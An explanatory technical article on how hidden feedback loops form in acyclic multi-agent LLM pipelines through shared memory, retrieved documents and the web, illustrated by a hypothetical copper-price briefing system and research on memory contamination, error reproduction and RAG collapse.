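# How feedback loops hide in acyclic agent graphs, and how to detect and limit them

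## Why an acyclic agent graph can still contain a loop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model plans what to do next, acts using tools such as a web search or a file editor, observes the result, and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, treats this cycle as what separates an agent from a plain prompt to a model. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know.

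Many builders arrange their agents so that work only moves forward, with each agent handing its finished result to the next. A diagram of such a system has no loops, but the running system can still have one because agents also affect each other through shared notes, files, search indexes and the people who read their output. The diagram may not show these connections.

### Directed acyclic graphs and why builders use them

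A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are connected by edges. In a directed graph, every edge is an arrow. The graph is acyclic if following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Every directed acyclic graph (DAG) has at least one topological order, a list of the nodes in which each arrow runs from an earlier node to a later one. A graph with a cycle has no such order, because every node on the cycle would have to come before itself.

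Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to agents as follows. A workflow is a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E). Each node v_i in V is an agent with a subtask x_i, and an edge (v_i, v_j) in E means that v_j can read the output of v_i. Given a query q, the agents run in topological order, and each one computes its answer from the query, its own subtask and the answers of the agents with an arrow into it:

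a_j = f_j(q, x_j, {a_i : (v_i, v_j) ∈ E})

One designated agent at the end produces the final output. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and calls the DAG a common choice for orchestrated agent pipelines. However, it requires the graph to be acyclic only within one round of execution, and a system may run for several rounds.

An acyclic graph mainly gives builders an order of execution. In an example from *Lesson 11* of the documentation for Strands Agents, an agent-building toolkit, a researcher agent sends its output to an analyst and a summarizer, which work in parallel, and a report writer waits for both. The lesson recommends graphs for workflows that a builder could draw on a whiteboard, and for processes that need a guaranteed order or an audit trail.

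A DAG run also ends, provided that each agent stops. If there are five agents and each runs once, the work is over after five executions. But each agent has its own internal cycle of planning and acting, and the graph doesn't limit how many times that cycle repeats.

The arrows also help engineers trace errors. If the final text contains a false number, the fault lies in the query, in the agent that produced the text, or in an agent connected to it by a path of arrows leading forward. An engineer can follow the arrows backward and ignore every other agent. Reid and colleagues call this practice attribution and list it among four governance practices that multi-agent systems make harder, partly because engineers may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. Staged designs make attribution easier. In industry consultations in mid-2026, they found that some tightly restricted customer-facing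 systems already pass work through a series of discrete hand-offs, often with only one agent active at a time.

The case for tracing blame this way depends on the list of arrows being complete. Gong and colleagues explicitly assume that every agent can see the query, but that whatever the agents derive from it travels only along the arrows in E.

### A collector, a writer and a checker

A hypothetical system produces a weekly briefing on copper prices. A collector agent searches for facts and passes them to a writer, which passes a draft to a checker. The checker corrects the draft and sends out the briefing. It also saves "lessons" in a notes store, such as a warning that a certain website is out of date. The next week, the collector reads the notes to decide where to look.

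The declared graph is the diagram or code that states which agent passes its output to which. Here it is short:

```
collector → writer → checker
```

It is acyclic, and one pass through it, from input to final output, is a run. The notes file is a store, meaning anything that keeps information and makes it available for later reading: a memory, a file system, a cache, a document index. The influence graph has an arrow for everything that in fact affects each agent's output, with stores, tools and people included. For the copper system it looks like this:

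```
collector → writer → checker → notes store → collector
```

The consequences can be undramatic. In the first week, the collector happens to take most of its figures from one trade newsletter. Figures from a single source tend to agree, so the checker finds no contradictions and saves a note that the newsletter is dependable. In the second week, the collector reads the note and goes to the newsletter first. The draft is even more consistent, and the checker saves a firmer note. After a couple of months, the briefing may rest almost entirely on the newsletter because of a chance choice in the first week. Each agent acted sensibly every time, and each run went from collector to checker as in the diagram.

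The declared graph omits the store because the usual formalism has no obvious place for it. Guan and colleagues describe an agent by its role and its "plugins", the external tools it can use, so tools sit inside the nodes. Sharing a store as a tool would not create an edge between two agents. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a paper on attacks through agent memory, describes the general case, in which one agent writes an item, the item later moves into shared memory, and another agent retrieves it in a subsequent round without ever having received a message from the first. The item affects a later prompt but does not appear in the current communication graph.

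Such stores are in ordinary use. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents MemClaw, a production service that lets a fleet of agents read and write shared memory. Agents can also share information without a dedicated memory product. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, but that agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars or codebases.

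### The unrolled graph

The cycle of influence in the second diagram looks impossible because causes come before their effects, so this week's briefing cannot affect this week's search.

The objection is correct about events. What the checker writes in week one affects the collector in week two, and the collector in week one is beyond its reach. To draw this properly, give every component a separate copy for each run. The result is the unrolled graph:

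```
collector₁ → writer₁ → checker₁ → store₁ → collector₂ → writer₂ → checker₂ → store₂ → collector₃ → …
```

There is also an arrow from store₁ to store₂, because old notes stay in the file. Every arrow runs forward in time, so the unrolled graph has no cycle, however many weeks the system runs. The influence graph of the same system folds all the copies of the collector into one node, which turns the path from collector₁ to collector₂ into a cycle. In the unrolled graph, feedback is a path from a component in one run to the same component in a later run.

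Statisticians who study time series use the same two kinds of graph. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski et al., 2026) distinguishes a full graph, which has a node for every variable at every time step, from a summary graph, which has one node per variable and leaves out time. In its example, a patient has two sensors and an intravenous drug, and the flow of the drug affects the patient's state one time step later. Full graphs are always acyclic, but summary graphs can have cycles because they omit the delay between cause and effect.

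*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in the system that places ads next to Bing search results. The paper models a single results page as an acyclic graph that runs from the user's intent through the query, the candidate ads and their scores to clicks and revenue. But the ads on one page, and the user's clicks on them, also affect what the same user wants at the next query. A one-page model cannot represent that effect, so the paper links many copies of the graph, one for each page the user sees.

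Continuing to use the one-page model requires what the paper calls an isolation assumption, that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. The paper warns that this holds only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny, with extra measurements to show when it fails. People who reason about a whole agent system from its declared graph make the same assumption, mostly without writing it down, when they treat each run as a fresh start. In the copper system, the assumption fails once the checker saves its first note.

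### Latent edges, hidden loops and loop gain

A latent edge is a path of influence that is in the influence graph but missing from the declared graph. In the example, the path from checker to store to collector is a latent edge.

A latent edge creates feedback on its own only when it carries influence from a later agent back to an earlier one on which the later agent depends. Between two agents on parallel branches, feedback takes a latent edge in each direction. If the collector also left a file that the checker reads, that latent edge would run forward, bypassing the writer. An engineer tracing a fault might overlook that route, but nothing would return to the collector. Gong and colleagues add forward links on purpose, to deliver evidence that an agent needs and its predecessors did not pass on, and they allow only links that cannot create a cycle.

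A hidden loop is a cycle in the influence graph that needs at least one latent edge. The declared edges of an acyclic workflow form no cycles, so any loop among its agents must be hidden. Finding cycles is routine with a full list of edges, but that list is hard to get.

The phrase predates today's agents. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) used it in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning*, and a 2015 paper from Google, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues), made it a standard term in machine learning. Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates in the long run. The 2015 paper separates direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a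 web page while another chooses the reviews, and each changes what users click on. The paper also lists "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, as a possible source of hidden loops. Adrian Colyer's *Machine Learning* (2016), a summary of the workshop paper, quotes an example in which a module that sets the font size of headlines starts to use predicted click rates as an input. Larger headlines attract more clicks, so the headlines grow without end. This earlier work mainly concerns models that update over time, but the copper system needs no retraining to form a loop, because a text file is enough to close it.

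How much a hidden loop matters depends on its loop gain, which is how much a component's later output changes per unit of change in its present output, after one trip round the loop:

loop gain = change in later output ÷ change in present output

Suppose somebody raises the newsletter's share of the collector's figures by 20 percentage points in one week. If the share in the following week is 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been, the gain is 0.5. A disturbance fades over repeated trips around the loop if the gain's absolute value stays below 1, and grows if it stays above 1. The gain can also be negative, as when a checker responds to heavy use of the newsletter with a note to look elsewhere, which pushes the share back down.

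*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) has a pair of equations that help to locate the gain. In a simplified form, with M_t for the memory at step t, x_t for the input and a_t for the agent's action:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t))

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t)

Here π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, R reads from memory, and U updates it. A change in a_t can reach the next action only through U and then R. If U discards the relevant note while summarizing, or R does not retrieve it for the next input, the gain on that pass is zero even though the path exists. So a loop may have no effect for many runs, then affect the one query that retrieves the old note. The gain also depends on what one measures, because text has no natural unit of change. A loop that strongly affects the choice of sources might barely affect length or tone.

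### Loops within a run and across runs

The loop in the copper system closes only across runs, because the collector finishes before the checker starts. In general, if each agent runs once and only one is active at a time, no loop involving more than one agent can close within a single run.

Parallel work removes that protection. In the Strands example, the analyst and the summarizer run at the same time, and neither is upstream of the other. Suppose a builder lets both edit one shared file. The analyst writes down a tentative finding, and the summarizer reads and paraphrases it. The analyst, still at work, then reads the summary and mistakes it for independent support, which closes the loop within minutes.

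A graph with one copy of each component per run is too coarse for this case because the analyst and the summarizer have arrows in both directions within a single run. *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects* (2025) states that a time-indexed graph is certain to be acyclic if no arrow joins two events in the same step, since arrows never run from a later step to an earlier one. A graph that treats a whole run as one step does not meet this condition. Unrolling it further, with a new copy each time an agent reads or writes, removes the cycle as before.

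A single run that starts with an empty store can expose the shared-file loop but never the copper loop, which requires a second run that reads what the first one stored. It may take many more runs before anyone notices the copper loop. Bottou and colleagues point out that each page contributes only a little to a user's satisfaction, and that the accumulated effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. Sculley and colleagues likewise found feedback harder to detect when it builds up gradually.

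### Retries, runaway agents and cascades

Some builders deliberately draw a loop in the workflow. For example, the checker might return a weak draft to the writer up to three times. This declared retry loop makes the workflow cyclic, so it falls outside the formal definition above, but anyone who reads the diagram can see the loop and limit it. Strands Agents permits such cycles, with instructions to set a maximum number of node executions.

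An agent that does not stop is a different failure. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions, such as model calls, with no effective bound. In one project it examines, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model's output includes another web search request, and adds each exchange to a growing message history. Nothing except the model's output can end the process. The paper's scanner checked 6,549 repositories of agent code and flagged 74 possible failures. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the repositories. The true share may be higher, since the scan covers only failures that are visible in source code. Such a loop shows up as a process that keeps running and a rising bill. In the copper system, every run ends on time and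 costs about the same as the last, so a cap on turns or spending would never be triggered.

A one-way cascade of errors is harder to distinguish from a hidden loop because the two can look identical in any single run. Gong and colleagues describe how an agent may replace its own correct answer with a wrong conclusion from upstream. Guan and colleagues describe a slower cascade, in which each agent paraphrases the previous one and omissions and biases accumulate at each step. Either kind can ruin a briefing even when the system has no feedback.

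The difference affects what an engineer has to repair. If the collector misread a table and the error only cascaded, correcting the collector is enough to make next week's run clean. But if the checker saved a lesson based on the misread table, the corrected collector will read that lesson next week and may go wrong again. The engineer then has to repair the store as well, and nothing in the declared graph indicates this.

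## Loops through shared memory

If a false note in the copper system's store misleads the collector, deleting the note may not be enough to fix the problem, depending on what else the system wrote while the note was there.

An error passes from one output to a later one in five steps: output, write, storage, retrieval, and later output. In the copper system, these steps lead from the checker's verdict on the newsletter to the collector's choice of sources a week later. An error has to get through every step, so a system can stop it at any of them. Researchers have mostly measured these steps in single agents that read their own past records.

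### What an agent writes down

The simplest policy is to save everything. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three alternatives, using three agents. One writes code to query hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies network attacks. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The percentages are success rates.

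| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference for the third. All four policies began with the same memory, so the decline must come from the agents' own stored output. Saving only what a language model approved helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than when it saved nothing. The last row is a best case, because a deployed agent rarely has the correct answer to compare with.

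*ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses a stricter filter to keep invented facts from entering memory and compounding over a long series of steps. The filter admits a fact only if the model's self-consistency score reaches a threshold, and it cut contamination by 31.8% and 26.6% on two benchmarks of real conversations. The true facts it rejected were mostly ones that the source only implied. Such a filter presumably does little against mistakes the model makes consistently.

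Even a good result is weak grounds for saving a lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that many memory updates that improve performance on the current task encode unsafe shortcuts or overly broad rules. In the copper system, the note about the newsletter would pass a test that checked only for improvement, since the briefings did become more consistent.

### What survives in storage

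Many memory systems merge a new record into an older one on the same subject, and a merge can either correct a mistake or preserve it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often mistakes persist. They had a model build memories from 20 sets of conversations with text and images, and planted one error at a time in the records just after the model wrote them. In 133 cases the error was a distortion, a plausible wrong value in place of the right one. The model then processed the rest of the conversation as usual and answered a question about the altered fact. Any change to a memory slightly alters what the model does later, so each case had a control run that reordered the sentences in the same records without changing the facts.

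At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The answer was wrong in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in the control runs, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted an affected record as evidence. Omissions did less damage. Of 130 planted omissions, 65% lasted to the end, and 28% of the answers were wrong, compared with 3% in the controls.

The 45% figure applies only to errors that passed a screening, because the researchers kept a distortion only if the altered records, read alone, led the model to the planted value. The system also did not write its answers back into memory, so the experiment covered only one pass from record to answer and no feedback loop could form.

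Whether an error did harm depended heavily on the other records. A distortion raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points over the control when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when another record or image did.

A loop can gradually weaken this protection. If an agent acts on a false record and writes up the result, memory then holds two records with the same error, and they look like independent confirmation. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of error in a store that an agent writes for itself and never edits, compares this to a debate in which an agent faces a misleading majority, except that the majority here consists of the agent's own past records.

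Errors of this kind are hard for a system to detect on its own. Jiang and colleagues also built a repair tool, in which the model that made the memory traces each answer back to the step where a fact went missing. The tool corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the planted distortions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that detecting an error that is consistent across the whole memory probably requires an outside signal.

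A record can also be true when the agent writes it but become false later. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes this risk for recommender systems, where stale memories can contaminate later rankings.

### What an agent retrieves and does with it

Agents usually retrieve stored records by similarity. Those that Xiong and colleagues tested look up the one, three or four stored tasks closest to the current one, so an error in a record about copper mines will probably never reach a question about exchange rates. But as the store grows, the closest match tends to get closer, which increases its influence. Xiong and colleagues find that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. They call this the experience-following property and also saw it with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

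The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one. Performance improved at once, so the errors in the examples had been hurting performance. The gap between the ordinary agent and the corrected one widened during the run under the two looser policies (save everything, and save what a model approves), but closed under the strict policy. A widening gap is consistent with errors causing further errors, but it doesn't prove a loop gain above 1, because a steady inflow of new mistakes could also widen the gap.

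Deleting records can help if the system can tell good records from bad ones. One method deletes a record if the tasks that used it as an example went badly on average. When task results were judged against correct answers, this method raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the method lowered the success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. In the published version of the study, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that some records that look correct are still poor or misleading examples, and that the system can identify them from the results of later tasks without extra work.

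### Error reproduction

Deleting a bad record does not undo what the agent did under its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can return as a result. The paper distinguishes two kinds of stored content, trajectories and abstractions. A trajectory records the agent's actions, what it observed and how the task ended, all for a single task. An abstraction is a lesson that the agent distils from trajectories, such as a rule, a summary or a skill.

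Suppose the store holds a faulty rule. The agent retrieves the rule, acts on it and saves the resulting trajectory. Later it distils new lessons from a batch of saved trajectories that includes this one, and one of the new lessons repeats the error. In the paper's notation:

s_parent → e_j → H → s_candidate

Here s_parent is the old rule, e_j is the trajectory it shaped, H is the set of records the agent distils from, and s_candidate is the new rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They distinguish it from ordinary propagation, in which the agent keeps reading the original rule and deleting that rule would stop the error.

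In the copper system, somebody notices the note about the newsletter and deletes it, but the logs of the past eight weeks remain. They contain eight briefings that relied on the newsletter and passed the check. When the checker next reviews the logs for lessons, it may well conclude that the newsletter is reliable and write the note again.

According to the paper, deleting a rule by itself leaves the stored trajectories unchanged, along with any stored lessons that descend from the rule. An engineer can then delete those lessons or revise the trajectories, but has to know which ones to change.

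### The Anti-Persistence design

Wang and colleagues propose to keep the trajectories and never store the lessons. Under their design, which they call Anti-Persistence, the agent writes fresh guidance for each task from similar past trajectories, uses it once and throws it away. It chooses among four modes. It can read the old records directly, extract action patterns from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures. The choice depends on how each mode did on similar past tasks:

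score(mode) = average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past attempts the agent looks up (at most ten), n is how many of them used the mode, and c is 0.5. The second term favours modes the agent has rarely tried on similar tasks. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance.

The experiment used three benchmarks, all in text: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld). Three models took part: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. It then faced a separate set of test tasks with its memory frozen. Wang and colleagues repeated everything with three random seeds and compared four memory designs by their average success on the test tasks after the tenth round:

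| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence beat the second and third designs in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and beat the fourth in eight. It also needed the fewest model calls on average. Adding stored lessons to stored trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

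Part of the advantage depends on tuning. The mode selector multiplies the weight of older feedback by 0.998 at each step. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the shopping tasks, this setting gave 54.0%. The three other settings that Wang and colleagues tried gave between 44.7% and 48.7%, all below the 50.7% of an agent that just keeps its trajectories. On the household tasks, every setting beat that agent.

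In a narrower comparison that held more factors constant, both versions of the agent wrote guidance for the current task, but only one stored it for later use.

| Model and benchmark | Discard | Keep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

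This is good evidence that stored lessons hurt these agents, especially the weaker one, but much weaker evidence for error reproduction, because the losses could come simply from agents rereading bad or ill-fitting lessons. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, pick out the good lessons from the shopping tasks, and gave them to the Anti-Persistence agent as a permanent, frozen layer. Success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. No new lesson could enter that layer, so a drop of this size can happen without old lessons producing new ones.

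The same filter did help an agent that kept only abstractions, raising its success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. So discarding everything has a drawback when an agent could reuse reliable knowledge, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In another test, on 30 tasks that involved operating apps, correct skills raised the success rate from 23% to 40%, while faulty ones lowered it only to 20%.

### Exposure, generation and admission

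The paper's appendix splits the reproduction of an error into three probabilities. It begins by flagging abstractions that seem harmful. An abstraction gets a flag if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. Then, for a single occasion on which the agent distils a new lesson:

- Exposure, q, is the probability that the source records include one made while a flagged abstraction was in the agent's context.
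- Generation, α, is the probability that the new lesson is itself flagged, given exposure.
- Admission, η, is the probability that the store accepts the new lesson, given exposure and a flag.

The probability that all three happen is the product qαη. If half of all occasions involve exposure, 40% of those yield a flagged lesson and the store accepts half of these, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

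According to the formula, an engineer can intervene by keeping exposed records out of the distilling step, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every flagged lesson before it enters the store. Deleting the original rule prevents new exposed records but leaves the old ones in place, so q may stay high for a long time. Anti-Persistence admits nothing to the store, which also keeps out flagged lessons.

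None of this gives the loop gain. Wang and colleagues say that α is neither a causal effect nor a growth factor. A positive α might just mean that the agent writes poor lessons at the same rate whatever it reads. Calculating the gain would require knowing how many more flagged lessons end up in the store because of one flagged lesson.

In most of the paper's six settings with suitable logs, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely than other lessons to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks. Wang and colleagues describe these links as associations only. Task difficulty could explain them, since a lesson retrieved mostly for hard tasks will look harmful, and so will its descendants. The paper also reports the aggregates without group sizes or a documented way of estimating uncertainty. A direct test would be to plant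 a faulty rule, delete it after a few rounds and check whether it reappeared more often than it arose in runs where it was never planted. The paper has no such test, so error reproduction is plausible, but the evidence for it is for now only suggestive.

Anti-Persistence does not fully remove the loop either. Temporary guidance shapes the agent's actions, the trajectory records those actions, and later guidance draws on the trajectory. In controlled tests, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) finds that agents reliably depend on raw records of past tasks but often overlook or misinterpret condensed summaries. This might help explain why stored lessons did so poorly. It also means that the trajectories Anti-Persistence keeps may influence agents more than the lessons it discards.

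### One store, several agents

A shared store can connect every agent to every other, while a private memory can connect an agent only to its own past. If n agents work in a chain and all of them read and write the same store, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible latent edges from a later agent back to an earlier one, or ten for five agents.

Agents that share a store also read notes they did not write. When the collector reads the checker's note, the text may not show that the note is based on the collector's own figures. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* calls this loss of origin provenance collapse and lists it among four failures of shared stores. The other three are leaks to unauthorized agents, the spread of outdated records, and unresolved contradictions.

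The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) collects some direct evidence. In one study it cites, malicious content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. Another study, on "memory contagion", involved no attacker, but a biased evaluator had influenced the stored records, and the bias reached later agents that used the same memory. That study found no level of contamination low enough to be safe, even with ideal consolidation of the records. These results suggest that checking each agent separately is not enough. They don't show how the figures from Wang and colleagues or from Jiang and colleagues would change in a shared store, where a second agent with its own evidence might well correct an error that a lone agent would repeat.

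Timing also matters more, because when several agents write at once, one can read a record that another is about to replace. According to the survey, shared agent memory inherits such problems from older distributed databases. Two runs with the same input may therefore differ in how agents influence each other through the store.

Shared stores often fail to deliver information. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 14.7% of the problems developers reported as memory and state problems. The most common kinds were lost context, with 42 reports, and inconsistent state between agents, with 36. Faults like these can break a loop, but they also make its path harder to find, because the record may not arrive during a test.

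A shared store makes repairs easier in one way, because a single deletion removes a record for every agent. In the copper system, deleting the checker's note removes it for both the collector and the writer. But if the collector also keeps a private log of its past searches, that log still contains the weeks of searches the collector ran while following the note, and whoever cleans the shared store has to know that the log exists.

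## Loops through retrieved documents and outside systems

The notes store in the copper system belongs to the team that runs it, so somebody can open the file and delete a bad note. Other loops run through places that the team does not control. Suppose the checker posts each briefing on a public website. A search engine indexes the page, and a few weeks later the collector, searching for copper news, finds the team's own briefing among the results:

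```
collector → writer → checker → website → search index → collector
```

The path from the checker back to the collector is again a latent edge. But other people can now quote or rewrite the briefing, and their versions stay online even if the team withdraws the original.

### How output returns through retrieval

*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a process in which a search component selects passages from a document collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. To prepare the collection, a program splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar lists.

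The loop closes when something the system wrote enters the collection. Some builders create this loop on purpose. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) describes a system whose design shows the loop openly. It saves an answer to the collection only if the answer passes checks on grounding, attribution and novelty. Across four sets of questions, what the paper calls coverage rose from 20.33% to 40.58%. The system added 140 documents, compared with 500 when it saved every answer.

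More often, a system's output probably gets back into its input as a side effect. A team might save its reports in a folder that the search tool indexes every night, or publish them on the web. Shared caches and wikis can also carry text back. The delay depends on how often the index updates. If it updates once a month, a test that runs the system twice in one afternoon will not find the loop.

### Collections that fill with model-written text

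In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their AI detectors' errors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share is 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central sites.

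Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that one detector flagged 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, but over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing firm Graphite, puts the share at about half of newly published articles, with little change since early 2025.

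AI search products already cite a good deal of AI-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four of these products on 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classed about 16% of the unique sources the products cited as AI-generated, according to the literature review in *User First Intelligence* (2026). In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found a much higher share, 42.7%, among the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026. Most of their questions were about comparing products, businesses and the like, which probably explains much of the difference.

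Search systems may also favour model-written text. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions and ten web pages for each. They added up to 20 articles per question, which a small model had written from those pages. With 20 added, model-written articles made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. They were even more overrepresented when they made up half the pool, taking 68% of the top ten with a keyword-based ranker and 76% with a language model as ranker. Final-answer accuracy stayed close to its starting level of 68%, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change in search results.

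Some of this preference arose because the researchers told the model to write like a search-optimization specialist and include keywords that help a page rank. The new articles were also correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%). When the researchers added deliberately misleading articles instead, these made up 19% of the keyword ranker's top ten and almost none of the language model's top ten.

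In 2024, researchers reported that neural retrievers, which match texts by meaning, prefer model-written passages to human-written ones with the same content. Later work traces this "source bias" to training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compared the E5 retriever before and after supervised training. Before, it strongly preferred model-written text on one benchmark and human text on another. Afterward, it preferred model-written text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that training on examples of relevant passages teaches retrievers to use superficial text features as a shortcut. If so, a builder can test for the preference and perhaps train it away.

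None of these figures demonstrates feedback, because to the collector an article by somebody else's model is just one more outside source.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

Druck and Smith tested the closed loop in simulation. They asked a model a question, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, and gave it web pages that a commercial AI product had cited for that question. The model answered ten times, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which joined or replaced the sources for the next round. They counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items.

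| How the model's own articles entered (comparison questions) | Questions | Collapsed in round 1 | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source in each round | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| One replaced one source in each round | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| One joined a searchable pool in each round | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| The same, in a larger experiment | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

The first three rows are for GPT-5.2 Chat and the last is for GPT-5.2. Answers from Google and Anthropic models also collapsed in most cases, and so did answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve a personal brand. Of all 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In a control without self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

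Even with only one self-written article among five to ten sources, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, compared with 28.7% when every source was self-written. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Its own articles answered the question more directly, but even among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model cited its own about three times as often as the others.

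Which items survive depends partly on chance. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers survived each time. Similarly, a chance choice in the first week could tie the copper briefing to one newsletter.

A loop can collapse even if its gain is not above 1. Druck and Smith compare this to rolling a die ten times, reweighting it to match the results, and repeating. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up in the first ten rolls, and then a 2 can never come up again. Options keep disappearing this way even though each round reproduces the previous one on average.

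Conditions in the simulations are harsher than on the web, because each round adds an article on exactly the question asked and nobody else publishes anything new. The simulations also measure variety, which answers can lose without becoming less accurate. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved RAG collapse is already happening.

### False corroboration

A document that returns to the system can also make it too confident. Suppose the collector reads in the newsletter that a mine will close, the briefing repeats the claim, and a trade blog rewrites the briefing. The next week, the collector finds the newsletter and the blog and counts them as two independent sources, even though the blog's claim came from the newsletter.

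To see how much this matters, suppose that closing and staying open are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that a source of this kind is four times as likely to report a closure if the mine really is closing. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

Two independent sources: 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1, which is 94%

One source and its copy: 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, or 4 to 1, which is 80%

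The copy multiplies the odds by 1 because, once the original exists, the copy would make the same claim whether or not the claim was true. The risk of error is still 20%, but the collector believes it is 6%. If a loop returns the claim in each of the next four weeks and the collector treats it as new evidence each time, the odds reach 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The collector is then 99.9% sure of a claim that is still only 80% likely to be true.

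Reading the reports more carefully may not help, because copied and independent reports can be identical. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that therefore no rule based only on the reports and their reliability can be right in both cases. In this example, the best compromise is about 87%, 7 points too high for a copy and 7 points too low for an independent source. A lineage record would show whether a report was copied.

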